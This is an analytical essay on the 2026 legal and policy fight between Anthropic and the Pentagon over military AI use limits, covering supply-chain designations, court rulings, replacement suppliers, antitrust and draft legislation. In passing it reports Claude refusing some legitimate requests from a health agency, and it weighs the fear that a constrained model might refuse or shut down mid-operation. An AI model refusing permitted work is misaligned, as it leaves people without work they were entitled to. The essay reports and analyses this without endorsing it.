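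The text can support either side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that it didn't mean to require malice for the others. But "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Courts often assume that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those before it, and adjusting a product with the customer's knowledge is not much like sabotage.

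FASCSA normally gives a supplier more warning than section 3252 does. The agency must notify the supplier of a proposed exclusion and allow 30 days for a response. But an agency head who finds an urgent national-security need may act first and give notice afterward, and Hegseth used this exception. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, describes the ruling as upholding an immediate blacklisting on urgent grounds. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon being able to keep using Claude for another 180 days. The best explanation is probably that removing a model from working systems takes time, while a ban on new purchases can start at once.

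A contractor may find it simplest to avoid a designated product altogether. If an aircraft maker's engineers use Claude to write software for both airliners and fighter jets, the designation affects only the fighter work, but the company would have to prove that no code written with Claude was used in the fighters. After the ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

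### Barring contractors from any business with the company

Hegseth's order of February 27 would have forced that choice on every contractor. It barred them from all commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had followed the order literally, Anthropic might have been unable to run Claude for anyone.

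The government conceded in court that the order had no legal basis. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote, since he lacked the authority to issue it. She declined, partly because he had never withdrawn the order and partly because the Pentagon could enforce it without saying so. A contractor that kept working with Anthropic might win fewer contracts without ever learning why.

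An unlawful order can seriously harm a company before a court stops it. Law firms soon warned clients to review their dealings with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Trade associations told the court about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

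Nobody can check that estimate, because Lin suspended the widest measures within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but she considered this weak evidence because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Even if that is right, the company still grew quickly enough to go public in November, whereas a smaller developer might not have survived until the injunction.

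### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would have compelled Anthropic to supply the Pentagon rather than shutting the company out. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4511, the president may require a company to accept an order and fill it before others if he considers the order necessary or appropriate for national defense and finds the company capable of filling it. A company that willfully refuses commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The power lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

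No court has decided whether the government can use this power to remove a limit on how it uses an AI model. The Commerce Department's rules for such orders (15 CFR 700.13) generally let a supplier reject one if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't sell what the buyer wants. Anthropic could argue that its two restrictions are regular terms and that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could answer that Claude Gov is the same software whatever the contract says, and that Anthropic's terms aren't regular because it already negotiates different rules for different agencies.

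The government would find it harder to make Anthropic train a new version of Claude that refused fewer requests. That product would not exist yet, and Anthropic might also claim that the First Amendment protects its decisions about its model's output.

An order under the act might cost Anthropic less than any other measure, because the government would have to pay for what it used, but it would do the most harm to the pledge. It would put Claude to the uses that Anthropic had promised to prevent, whereas every other measure removes Claude from the government's systems and so leaves the promise intact. The threat of an order also undermined the government's later case. Lin noted that Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called the company a danger.

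### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit issued its own, by a 2–1 vote, on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | President's order, ban on contractors, section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
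| Does a risk require bad intent? | Yes, such as an intent to sabotage | No |
| Anthropic's technical control | None once the Pentagon has installed the model, so the alleged risk had no basis | Limits on a model could still make it stop unexpectedly |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Could it act without prior notice? | No | Yes |
| Result | Measures unlawful; Pentagon free to change supplier | Exclusion of Claude upheld |

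Both rulings can stand because each court reviewed a different decision under a different statute. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear FASCSA cases, so Lin could not rule on that designation. Appeals from her decisions go to the Ninth Circuit, so the D.C. Circuit's precedents don't bind her. The statutes also use different terms, and Anthropic could be a "person" who might "manipulate" a system without being an "adversary" who might "subvert" one.

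The findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, because they concern the same officials and the same week.

#### Anthropic's control over Claude

Michael's memo rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector answered in sworn statements that the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it.

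The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and its explanation changed. Michael swore on March 17 that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk of updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a future version with hidden flaws. At a hearing on July 30, they said that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not inspect them as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That description is fair, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. Lin concluded that only the government's distrust set Anthropic apart.

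The D.C. Circuit's majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, which doesn't require remote access. Katsas had made a similar point when the court heard the case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes him saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". If the danger is a refusal that Anthropic trained into the model before delivery, it makes no difference that the company can't turn the model off remotely.

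The concern that a model might refuse a request during a battle is reasonable in general. The ordinary version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from a health agency in 2025, and a refusal in battle would be far more serious. But the concern doesn't apply well to the disputed restrictions, because they were contract terms. A contract term can't make a model refuse a request, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to enforce these.

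Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025, gives the Pentagon better support. He said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. A commander can't wait for a company to answer the phone during a missile attack. Lin described the same proposal as an offer to relax the restrictions, and both descriptions may be accurate. A company that wants to keep a limit would do better to agree on any exceptions in advance, so that no one has to ask for permission in an emergency.

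Joel Thayer, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, put its case more carefully than the government had. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, he accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". In his view, the problem arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that the armed forces depend on, even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This argument justifies replacing the supplier, but it gives no reason for the Treasury to stop using Claude too.

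#### Speech or refusal?

The two courts also disagreed about what had provoked the government. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to the order's text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for talking about the refusal in public. The difference matters because the First Amendment protects a company's public criticism much more clearly than its negotiating position.

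The government's best evidence that it was not punishing Anthropic for its speech is that Amodei had written about the dangers of military AI for years, and nothing happened to the company until it rejected the Pentagon's terms. Lin gave several reasons to doubt this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while it received security clearances and praise. No one at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The orders attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.

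The government also weakened its own argument by telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the Pentagon's rights under the contract. If that was the real fear, accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have removed it.

Lin's evidence is very strong for the president's order and the ban on contractors, which did no more for military security than a narrower step would have. It is weaker for the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, because Hegseth had already ordered his department to avoid models with extra restrictions and might well have replaced Claude even if Amodei had never spoken to a journalist. Both courts may therefore be roughly right about the measures they each reviewed.

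#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented from the September ruling. She had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the May argument. Her dissent concerned whether Anthropic met FASCSA's definition of a supply-chain risk, and she evidently thought it did not. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that it did, but this is almost certainly an error, since that would have been a reason to join the majority. Her view would bring FASCSA closer to section 3252 as Lin reads it, and the Pentagon would then need some evidence that a supplier might do more than insist on its terms.

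### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's ruling.

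A recent D.C. Circuit decision may help Anthropic argue that it was entitled to notice. On August 18, a panel ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that case repeatedly. It would be strange for a Chinese company to have a stronger right to be heard than an American one, but the government can answer that FASCSA has its own rule for urgent cases.

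The full court had not publicly ruled on the petition by early December. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast. Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, the designation will probably stay in force until the court rules.

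The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. ABC News reported that the government was expected to fight her August decision too, but no such appeal appears to have become public. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a civil judgment. It may have filed an appeal without attracting attention, or it may have decided that it no longer needed to win in California because the FASCSA designation already gives the Pentagon what it wanted most.

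### What a company can safely refuse

A company can safely decline to sell to the Pentagon at all. Neither ruling suggests that it must accept a contract, and only an order under the Defense Production Act could require it to. It can also explain its reasons publicly. Lin's decision strongly protects that speech, and the D.C. Circuit found only that the government had not punished such speech in this case, not that it may do so.

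A company that refuses can be fairly confident that the Pentagon can't legally restrict the rest of its business. The government has conceded that it can't order contractors to cut all ties with a company, and if it tried again, a judge would probably issue an injunction quickly. But customers may leave in the weeks before the judge acts, and some may not come back.

A company that sells to the Pentagon and insists on a limit risks losing more than the contract in dispute. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove the company's products from all its own systems and bar its contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic could afford that because defense was a small part of its business. A startup that earned $40 million of its $50 million in revenue from defense contractors could hardly refuse any of the Pentagon's demands.

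The ruling may be most dangerous for companies that use technical controls to enforce their pledges. Anthropic's restrictions were only written terms, yet the majority considered the possibility that a constrained model would shut down a good enough reason to exclude Claude. A developer that runs its own classifiers and can block a request during an operation fits the word "manipulate" much better, which makes it easier to designate. If the Pentagon has tested and approved those controls in advance, the company can argue that nothing about them is unexpected, but no court has considered that defense.

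It is also unclear how far other agencies could go. FASCSA gives the head of every executive agency the same power it gives the defense secretary. Suppose a developer refuses to let the Department of Homeland Security use its model to track immigrants' relatives through purchased data. The homeland security secretary could argue that a model with such a limit might fail in an emergency, and on that basis exclude it from the department's systems and direct contractors not to use it in their work for the department. The court's reasoning in upholding Hegseth's decision would seem to support that decision too, unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court narrows it.

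## Judging whether other suppliers will fill the gap

A company that refuses to allow a use, and survives the punishment, keeps only its own model out of that use. The government can still use another supplier's model if it is good enough, which depends on the task. Tracing where millions of phones spend the night is mostly database work, and a model a year behind the best could probably write the queries. Replacing Claude inside a targeting system during a war is much harder. In 2026 the Pentagon signed up other suppliers within days but needed months to start using their models.

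### How quickly other companies signed

xAI moved first. By February 23, four days before President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, it had accepted the "all lawful use" standard and agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The Pentagon had also gone back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but a source told Axios that the two were "not close to getting a deal".

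The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic by the night of February 27. That morning, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) suggested that this could complicate the search for a replacement. It hardly did, because OpenAI believed it could protect the same limits in a contract that allowed all lawful purposes. Companies that share a red line can therefore still disagree about which contracts cross it.

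Google agreed to classified use of its Gemini models in late April. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its secret and top-secret networks (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*).

The Pentagon had gained fewer new substitutes than the total of eight companies suggests. OpenAI, Google and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) had already signed. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter mostly as hosts for other companies' models. *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a New York Times story in the Miami Herald, described the cloud agreements as less significant for that reason. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still finalizing the details.

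### What the eight accepted

The Pentagon has not published the agreements. What is known comes from company statements, leaks and people familiar with the talks.

| Company | Main contribution | Known terms | Limits of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok models | All lawful use | None known |
| OpenAI | GPT models | All lawful purposes, with qualifications | Clauses on surveillance and weapons, plus its own safeguards |
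| Google | Gemini models | All lawful use; Google adjusts safety settings on request | Language against both contested uses, but no veto |
| Nvidia | Open models and chips | No usage policy or license stricter than US law | None known |
| Reflection | Open models | Lawful operational use | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | Lawful operational use | Unknown |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services | Lawful operational use | Unknown |
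| Oracle | Cloud services | Lawful operational use | Unknown |

Nvidia seems to have given up the most. A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) cites a person familiar with the agreement as saying Nvidia will allow "full and effective use" of its technology, including for developing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's use must be consistent with Americans' constitutional rights, but the law already requires that. The Pentagon also used that phrase in its own announcement to describe the developers it wants, so other contracts may contain it.

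Google's limits are weaker than they sound. Under the contract, according to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon should not put Gemini to either contested use "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, that wording allows both uses with appropriate oversight, and the contract gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Around the same time, Google left a $100 million drone-swarm program. A company can stay out of a project without a special contract clause, but the program can continue with other firms.

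At least one more agreement contains a limit of some kind. *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Finley and O'Brien, 2026) describes a contract that calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, but the article's source didn't name the company. People briefed on the negotiations also told The New York Times that some companies had received safeguards akin to those Anthropic wanted. If so, the Pentagon may have objected less to what Anthropic wanted to limit than to the limits being absolute, or to a supplier arguing about them in public. But "akin" could also describe Google's wording, which is far weaker than Anthropic's.

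In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Hegseth for all eight contracts and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms that it had not offered Anthropic (Warren, 2026). She complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the lawful-use standard, despite earlier requests. Until someone publishes the contracts, outsiders can't tell how many of the eight companies would refuse anything.

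### What the refusal bought in time

Defense officials conceded in February that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and over the next few months they were right. The Marine Corps told Janes on March 20 that it would not use Claude in Maven, but other parts of the military kept using it in Maven for operations against Iran. At the start of May, nine weeks after OpenAI signed its agreement, a company spokesperson said that its tools were still not running on classified networks. The New York Times reported "growing pains and technical problems" in the move to ChatGPT and Gemini, and intelligence analysts still depended on Claude.

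Even unclassified deployment took longer than planned. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

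The removal took about seven months, but a forbidden use could have started sooner on another model, because the Pentagon didn't have to finish moving its old work before starting something new. For example, location records bought from a data broker are not usually classified. Gemini was already available on unclassified systems when Anthropic refused, so an agency that wanted to analyze such records would not have had to wait.

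A use that depended on Maven would have been delayed longer. Claude was still central to Maven in late May, and Emil Michael said on September 10 that Maven's work had moved "months ago", which suggests it moved by July. The refusal might have delayed such a use by about three to five months, or less if Grok was running on Maven earlier. Both estimates concern hypothetical uses, since the Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use AI in either of the contested ways.

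The Pentagon has not published the cost of the migration, and in May it didn't say how much, if anything, it was paying the eight companies. Some of the expense would have come even without the dispute, because Michael considered it a mistake to rely on one model.

### How good the replacements are

The only known comparison began in early March, when the Pentagon asked 25 heavy AI users in five regional commands to try rival models. A senior defense official described the tests in *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star. Some users had expected to prefer Claude, but the official said they resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon had feared. Models gave different answers to the same prompt, and rewording the prompt for each model improved the results.

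This is weak evidence that the replacements are as good. The official gave no scores or rankings, and the tests ran on a platform separate from Maven, so we can infer little from them about targeting. Michael's praise for the replacements on Maven is more relevant, but he offered no measurements either.

Small differences between models probably don't matter for much of the Pentagon's work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that a lot of it is filling in rigid forms and formatting talking points. Several companies' models can do these tasks.

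Cybersecurity was different, at least in the spring. The National Security Agency reportedly kept using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for software flaws while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of the company. White House officials, impressed and worried by the model, pushed for a compromise. Mythos gave Anthropic bargaining power that its older models no longer provided, but its lead may not last. Michael predicted in May that rivals would release models with "similar capabilities" every month or two.

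### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models are a different kind of substitute, because the developer can't withdraw a model the government has already downloaded. Nvidia and Reflection both make open-weight models, which Michael has called a priority as an American alternative to China's. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* announces that Palantir has built a product for US agencies on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Palantir, which brought Claude into classified systems, can therefore also offer a model from Nvidia, which has reportedly agreed not to restrict lawful use.

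An agency that holds the weights can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests, or install it on a drone. If Nvidia's next chief executive opposed autonomous weapons, the company could refuse to supply new models, but the copies already on military computers would keep working.

There is little sign that open models replaced Claude in 2026. Michael said Maven's users had moved to ChatGPT and Grok. As Warren pointed out, Reflection had not publicly released a model by July, though the Pentagon may have had access to an unreleased one. Open models may also be weaker than the best closed ones, and no public test compares them on military work. They matter because they give the Pentagon a minimum capability it can use without any company's consent, and that minimum rises as better ones are released.

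### What refusal cost and gained Anthropic

Other suppliers can see what happened to Anthropic before deciding whether to follow it. The Pentagon agreement was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, so the losses came mainly from other customers. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other providers and expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Several defense-technology companies also dropped Claude, McNamee reports. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody can check Anthropic's claim that its losses total billions.

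The refusal also won Anthropic support in Silicon Valley, where it competes for engineers, and in the days that followed Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Downloads bring in little money unless people subscribe.

Anthropic's revenue growth sped up in the same period. The company put its annualized revenue at $14 billion in mid-February, shortly before the break, and said revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At exactly tenfold a year, annualized revenue would have reached about $44 billion by mid-August. Actual third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year.

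It would be a mistake to credit the refusal with that growth, because Anthropic released much better models in those months, businesses were buying more AI in general, and a court had suspended the widest sanctions within four weeks. Without the dispute, the company might have grown even faster. The figures show only that refusing the Pentagon didn't cripple a company that was already growing very fast and sold mostly to private customers. A rival with slower growth or more government business can't count on the same result.

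### The odds that every supplier holds

Suppliers can prevent a use altogether only if all those with an adequate model refuse it. Suppose each of five suppliers has an independent 0.8 probability of holding a red line. The probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With eight suppliers it falls to about 0.17, and each would need a probability of about 0.92 for even odds that all eight hold.

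But companies watch one another and negotiate with the same customer, so their decisions aren't independent. Suppose the Pentagon has an even chance of accepting a common clause protecting the red line. Each company holds with probability 0.95 if the Pentagon accepts the clause and 0.65 if it doesn't. Each company's overall probability is still 0.8, but the companies now tend to hold or give way together, which makes it more likely that all of them hold. Publicly punishing one company also affects them all, but it makes each less likely to hold. The last row assumes that it cuts each company's probability to 0.5.

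| Hypothetical assumption | All five hold | All eight hold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, 0.8 each | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Possible common clause, still 0.8 each on average | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Independent decisions after a public punishment, 0.5 each | 0.03 | 0.004 |

The punishment became an argument for companies to give in. Fortune (2026) noted in May that Google could defend its agreement by pointing to the legal and business risks of refusing, and to the other companies that had already accepted similar terms. The second argument gets stronger as more companies sign. According to the New York Times, defense officials also hoped the new agreements would persuade Anthropic to drop its objections.

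If the account of Nvidia's contract is right, the chance that every supplier keeps its limits is lower than any figure in the table. Nvidia would have promised not to restrict any lawful use, so that chance would be close to zero however firm the others are. The other companies' limits would then matter only for tasks that Nvidia's models can't do well enough.

### Could the companies refuse together?

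An obvious answer is for the leading developers to adopt the same red lines and refuse any contract without them. Employees of Google and OpenAI called for something close to this in their February open letter. Altman said OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. An agreement among competitors is legally quite different from a common term set by the customer, as Altman's proposal would be.

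Section 1 of the Sherman Act (15 U.S.C. § 1) prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include joint refusals to sell. The closest precedent is probably *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal even though better pay might have improved the defense of the poor.

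AI companies could reply that they are seeking only a limit on use, not more money. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because its aim was political. But the boycotters were citizens seeking equal rights, not competitors agreeing on the terms of their own sales. The companies would also profit from their agreement, since none of them could lose a contract to a less scrupulous rival.

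A safety argument might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agreed with each other not to supply autonomous weapons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful and left that judgment to Congress. A court might treat an agreement against autonomous weapons more leniently than one that affected prices, but the companies would still risk a case from the Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act and is part of the same administration as the Pentagon.

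The companies could use the Justice Department's business review procedure (28 CFR 50.6) to ask in advance whether it would challenge an agreement. The Defense Production Act also provides an antitrust defense for some voluntary agreements among companies (50 U.S.C. § 4558), but only if the government sponsors them. Both options are realistic only under an administration that wants the limit or at least doesn't mind it.

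Each company may still decide on its own to refuse a use, publish its reasons, and keep refusing after seeing what its rivals do. Similar decisions by several companies are not illegal without an agreement between them. Publishing the exact contract language would help, because a second company could then ask the Pentagon for the same clause without talking to the first. A promise to refuse only if named competitors also refuse would be riskier, since a prosecutor could call it an invitation to collude.

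Companies may also jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit competitors from lobbying together for legislation, even when they would benefit from it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they oppose mass domestic surveillance, so they could lawfully lobby Congress together to ban it. But they would risk violating antitrust law if they agreed among themselves not to sell to an agency that conducts it.

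## Who should set the limits, and how legislation could do it

A ban passed by Congress would cover every supplier and every agency, which no company's refusal can do. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what should happen until such a law exists. The Pentagon held that the government alone should decide on lawful uses, while Anthropic held that a developer may still refuse them.

### The argument against supplier limits

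The Pentagon argues that the law should be the only limit on how the armed forces use a model they have bought. Elected officials answer to voters for the use of force, and in the Pentagon's view, a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation moves part of that decision to unelected executives. The Pentagon also argues that commanders need tools that won't fail them in battle. Hegseth was the most blunt, insisting that nobody outside the Pentagon could make rules for how it uses AI, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). Emil Michael took much the same view, while Joel Thayer objected only to suppliers that keep control after a sale.

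The argument for leaving the limits to elected officials is weaker here than for most military decisions, because voters can only punish what they know about. Senator Warren was still asking for the Pentagon's AI contracts in July, and the any-lawful-use clause came from an appointed secretary's memorandum, not from a vote. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, cited a lack of transparency and President Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran when he opposed this year's defense bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Still, voters took both houses of Congress away from the president's party in November, and the Pentagon's supporters can fairly answer that even badly informed voters have more control over a defense secretary than over Dario Amodei or Anthropic's other founders.

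It is also doubtful that a refusal amounts to a veto. Anthropic could keep its own product out of some operations, but it could not stop them, and Hegseth had other vendors. This argument weakens as a company's lead grows. If only one model could find the flaws in an enemy's air-defense software and its maker refused to allow that, the maker would in effect be deciding for the country. Anthropic's Mythos may have come close to that position in cybersecurity in the spring. The Pentagon's objection is therefore strongest against a company whose model has no substitute, and only such a company can prevent a use by refusing it.

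The need for dependable tools counts against remote switches and blocking classifiers, but much less against a written limit that a commander knows about in advance. The Pentagon's own strategy is also in tension with that need. Rosen notes that under the January memorandum, the department is to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning model behavior that doesn't fully match what people intend. The department has therefore already decided to tolerate some failures for the sake of speed.

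Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises show that the elected government should have the final word, but it can use that authority to accept a supplier's limit. Rosen points out that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the 2025 agreement. For some months, then, the limits were the government's choice as well as the company's.

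### The argument for supplier limits

Anthropic's side argues that a seller is ordinarily free to choose its terms, that the company that trained a model knows better than the buyer where it is unreliable, and that a developer may hold a limit at least until the law catches up with what models make possible. Amodei has made each of these arguments. The Google and OpenAI employees who supported Anthropic in court relied mainly on the third.

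Defense suppliers have never had complete freedom over their sales. The government can compel sales under the Defense Production Act, and a missile maker does not choose the targets. Software is a better comparison for AI models than missiles, because licenses have long restricted how buyers may use it. But if every leading developer adopted the same restriction, the government could not avoid it by switching to another leading developer, and the restriction would have much the same effect as a law without any legislature having approved it.

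An AI company's knowledge of its model is a better reason to warn the military about a use than to ban it. Anthropic may know how often Claude mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, but a commander knows whether the alternative is a rested analyst with an hour to spare or a young soldier with binoculars. The company also can't see how its model is used on classified networks, as Amodei's uncertainty about the Minab strike showed. And reliability has little to do with the strongest objection to mass surveillance, since a model that compiled a perfectly accurate file on every American would be more dangerous than one that made mistakes.

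The best reply to the claim that the law lags is that legislators sometimes leave a gap on purpose. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal records from data brokers. The Senate never voted on it. The Pentagon could therefore argue that Anthropic was trying to get by contract what others had failed to get from Congress. However, a bill that passes one chamber and stalls in the other is poor evidence that legislators approve of the practice. Congress had also not considered what happens when a model can read all the records an agency buys.

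A limit meant to last "until the law catches up" also needs an end point. Anthropic's weapons limit has one, at least in principle, because Amodei accepted that better models could remove the objection. The surveillance limit has no clear end point. If Congress expressly authorized the Pentagon to analyze every American's location history, the law would have caught up, but Amodei would presumably still object that the practice is incompatible with democracy. Anthropic could then defend its refusal only by arguing that a seller is free to refuse.

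Rosen accepts much of the argument about gaps in the law but rejects contracts as the remedy. She notes that the gaps predate the Trump administration, and that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards hurriedly and in private, without congressional oversight. A company's limits are hardly more democratic than the department's decisions when both are made in secret. The Pentagon has the better argument about who should decide, but Anthropic was right that Congress mostly hadn't decided on these two uses.

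### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The committee sent the draft to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The AI provisions mostly follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and include large parts of a bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to Arms Control Today, the Republican majority accepted the provisions into the base draft. Kelly still voted against the bill as a whole.

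Under the draft, the Pentagon would have to ensure that its personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase from Directive 3000.09. Kelly adds a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. To make both phrases more concrete, the draft would require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and end an engagement. Systems must also keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and have fail-safes that permit manual control. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

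O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That is probably too strong, because a system can *enable* responsibility without anyone approving a strike. If a commander sends out a drone to hunt tanks and an operator can call it back, both can exercise responsibility even though the drone picks the tanks. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to the committee, the same bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

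Kelly's original Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), also defined "use of force" narrowly, as "kinetic" force against a target, which roughly means a physical attack. The definition would probably not cover an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers during a cyberattack, even though people might die.

The draft has two outright prohibitions that go beyond the directive. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. As summarized there, the surveillance ban looks broader than Anthropic's, because it covers surveillance at any scale and protects noncitizens in the country as well as citizens. But Arms Control Today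 finds the committee's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. An agency would look for leeway in the cases the draft leaves unspecified, such as the use of records it had bought legally.

| Subject | Senate committee's June draft | Company red lines | Which is stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Allowed, with human judgment, supervision and a way to stop them | Anthropic: no fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI: its models may not direct autonomous weapons | The companies |
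| Domestic surveillance | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of individuals in the US | Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI: the same, and its contract adds deliberate tracking through purchased data | Possibly the draft, depending on its exceptions |
| Nuclear launch | AI may not make the decision | No separate red line, though OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions might apply | The draft |
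| Testing and target records | Required | None | The draft |

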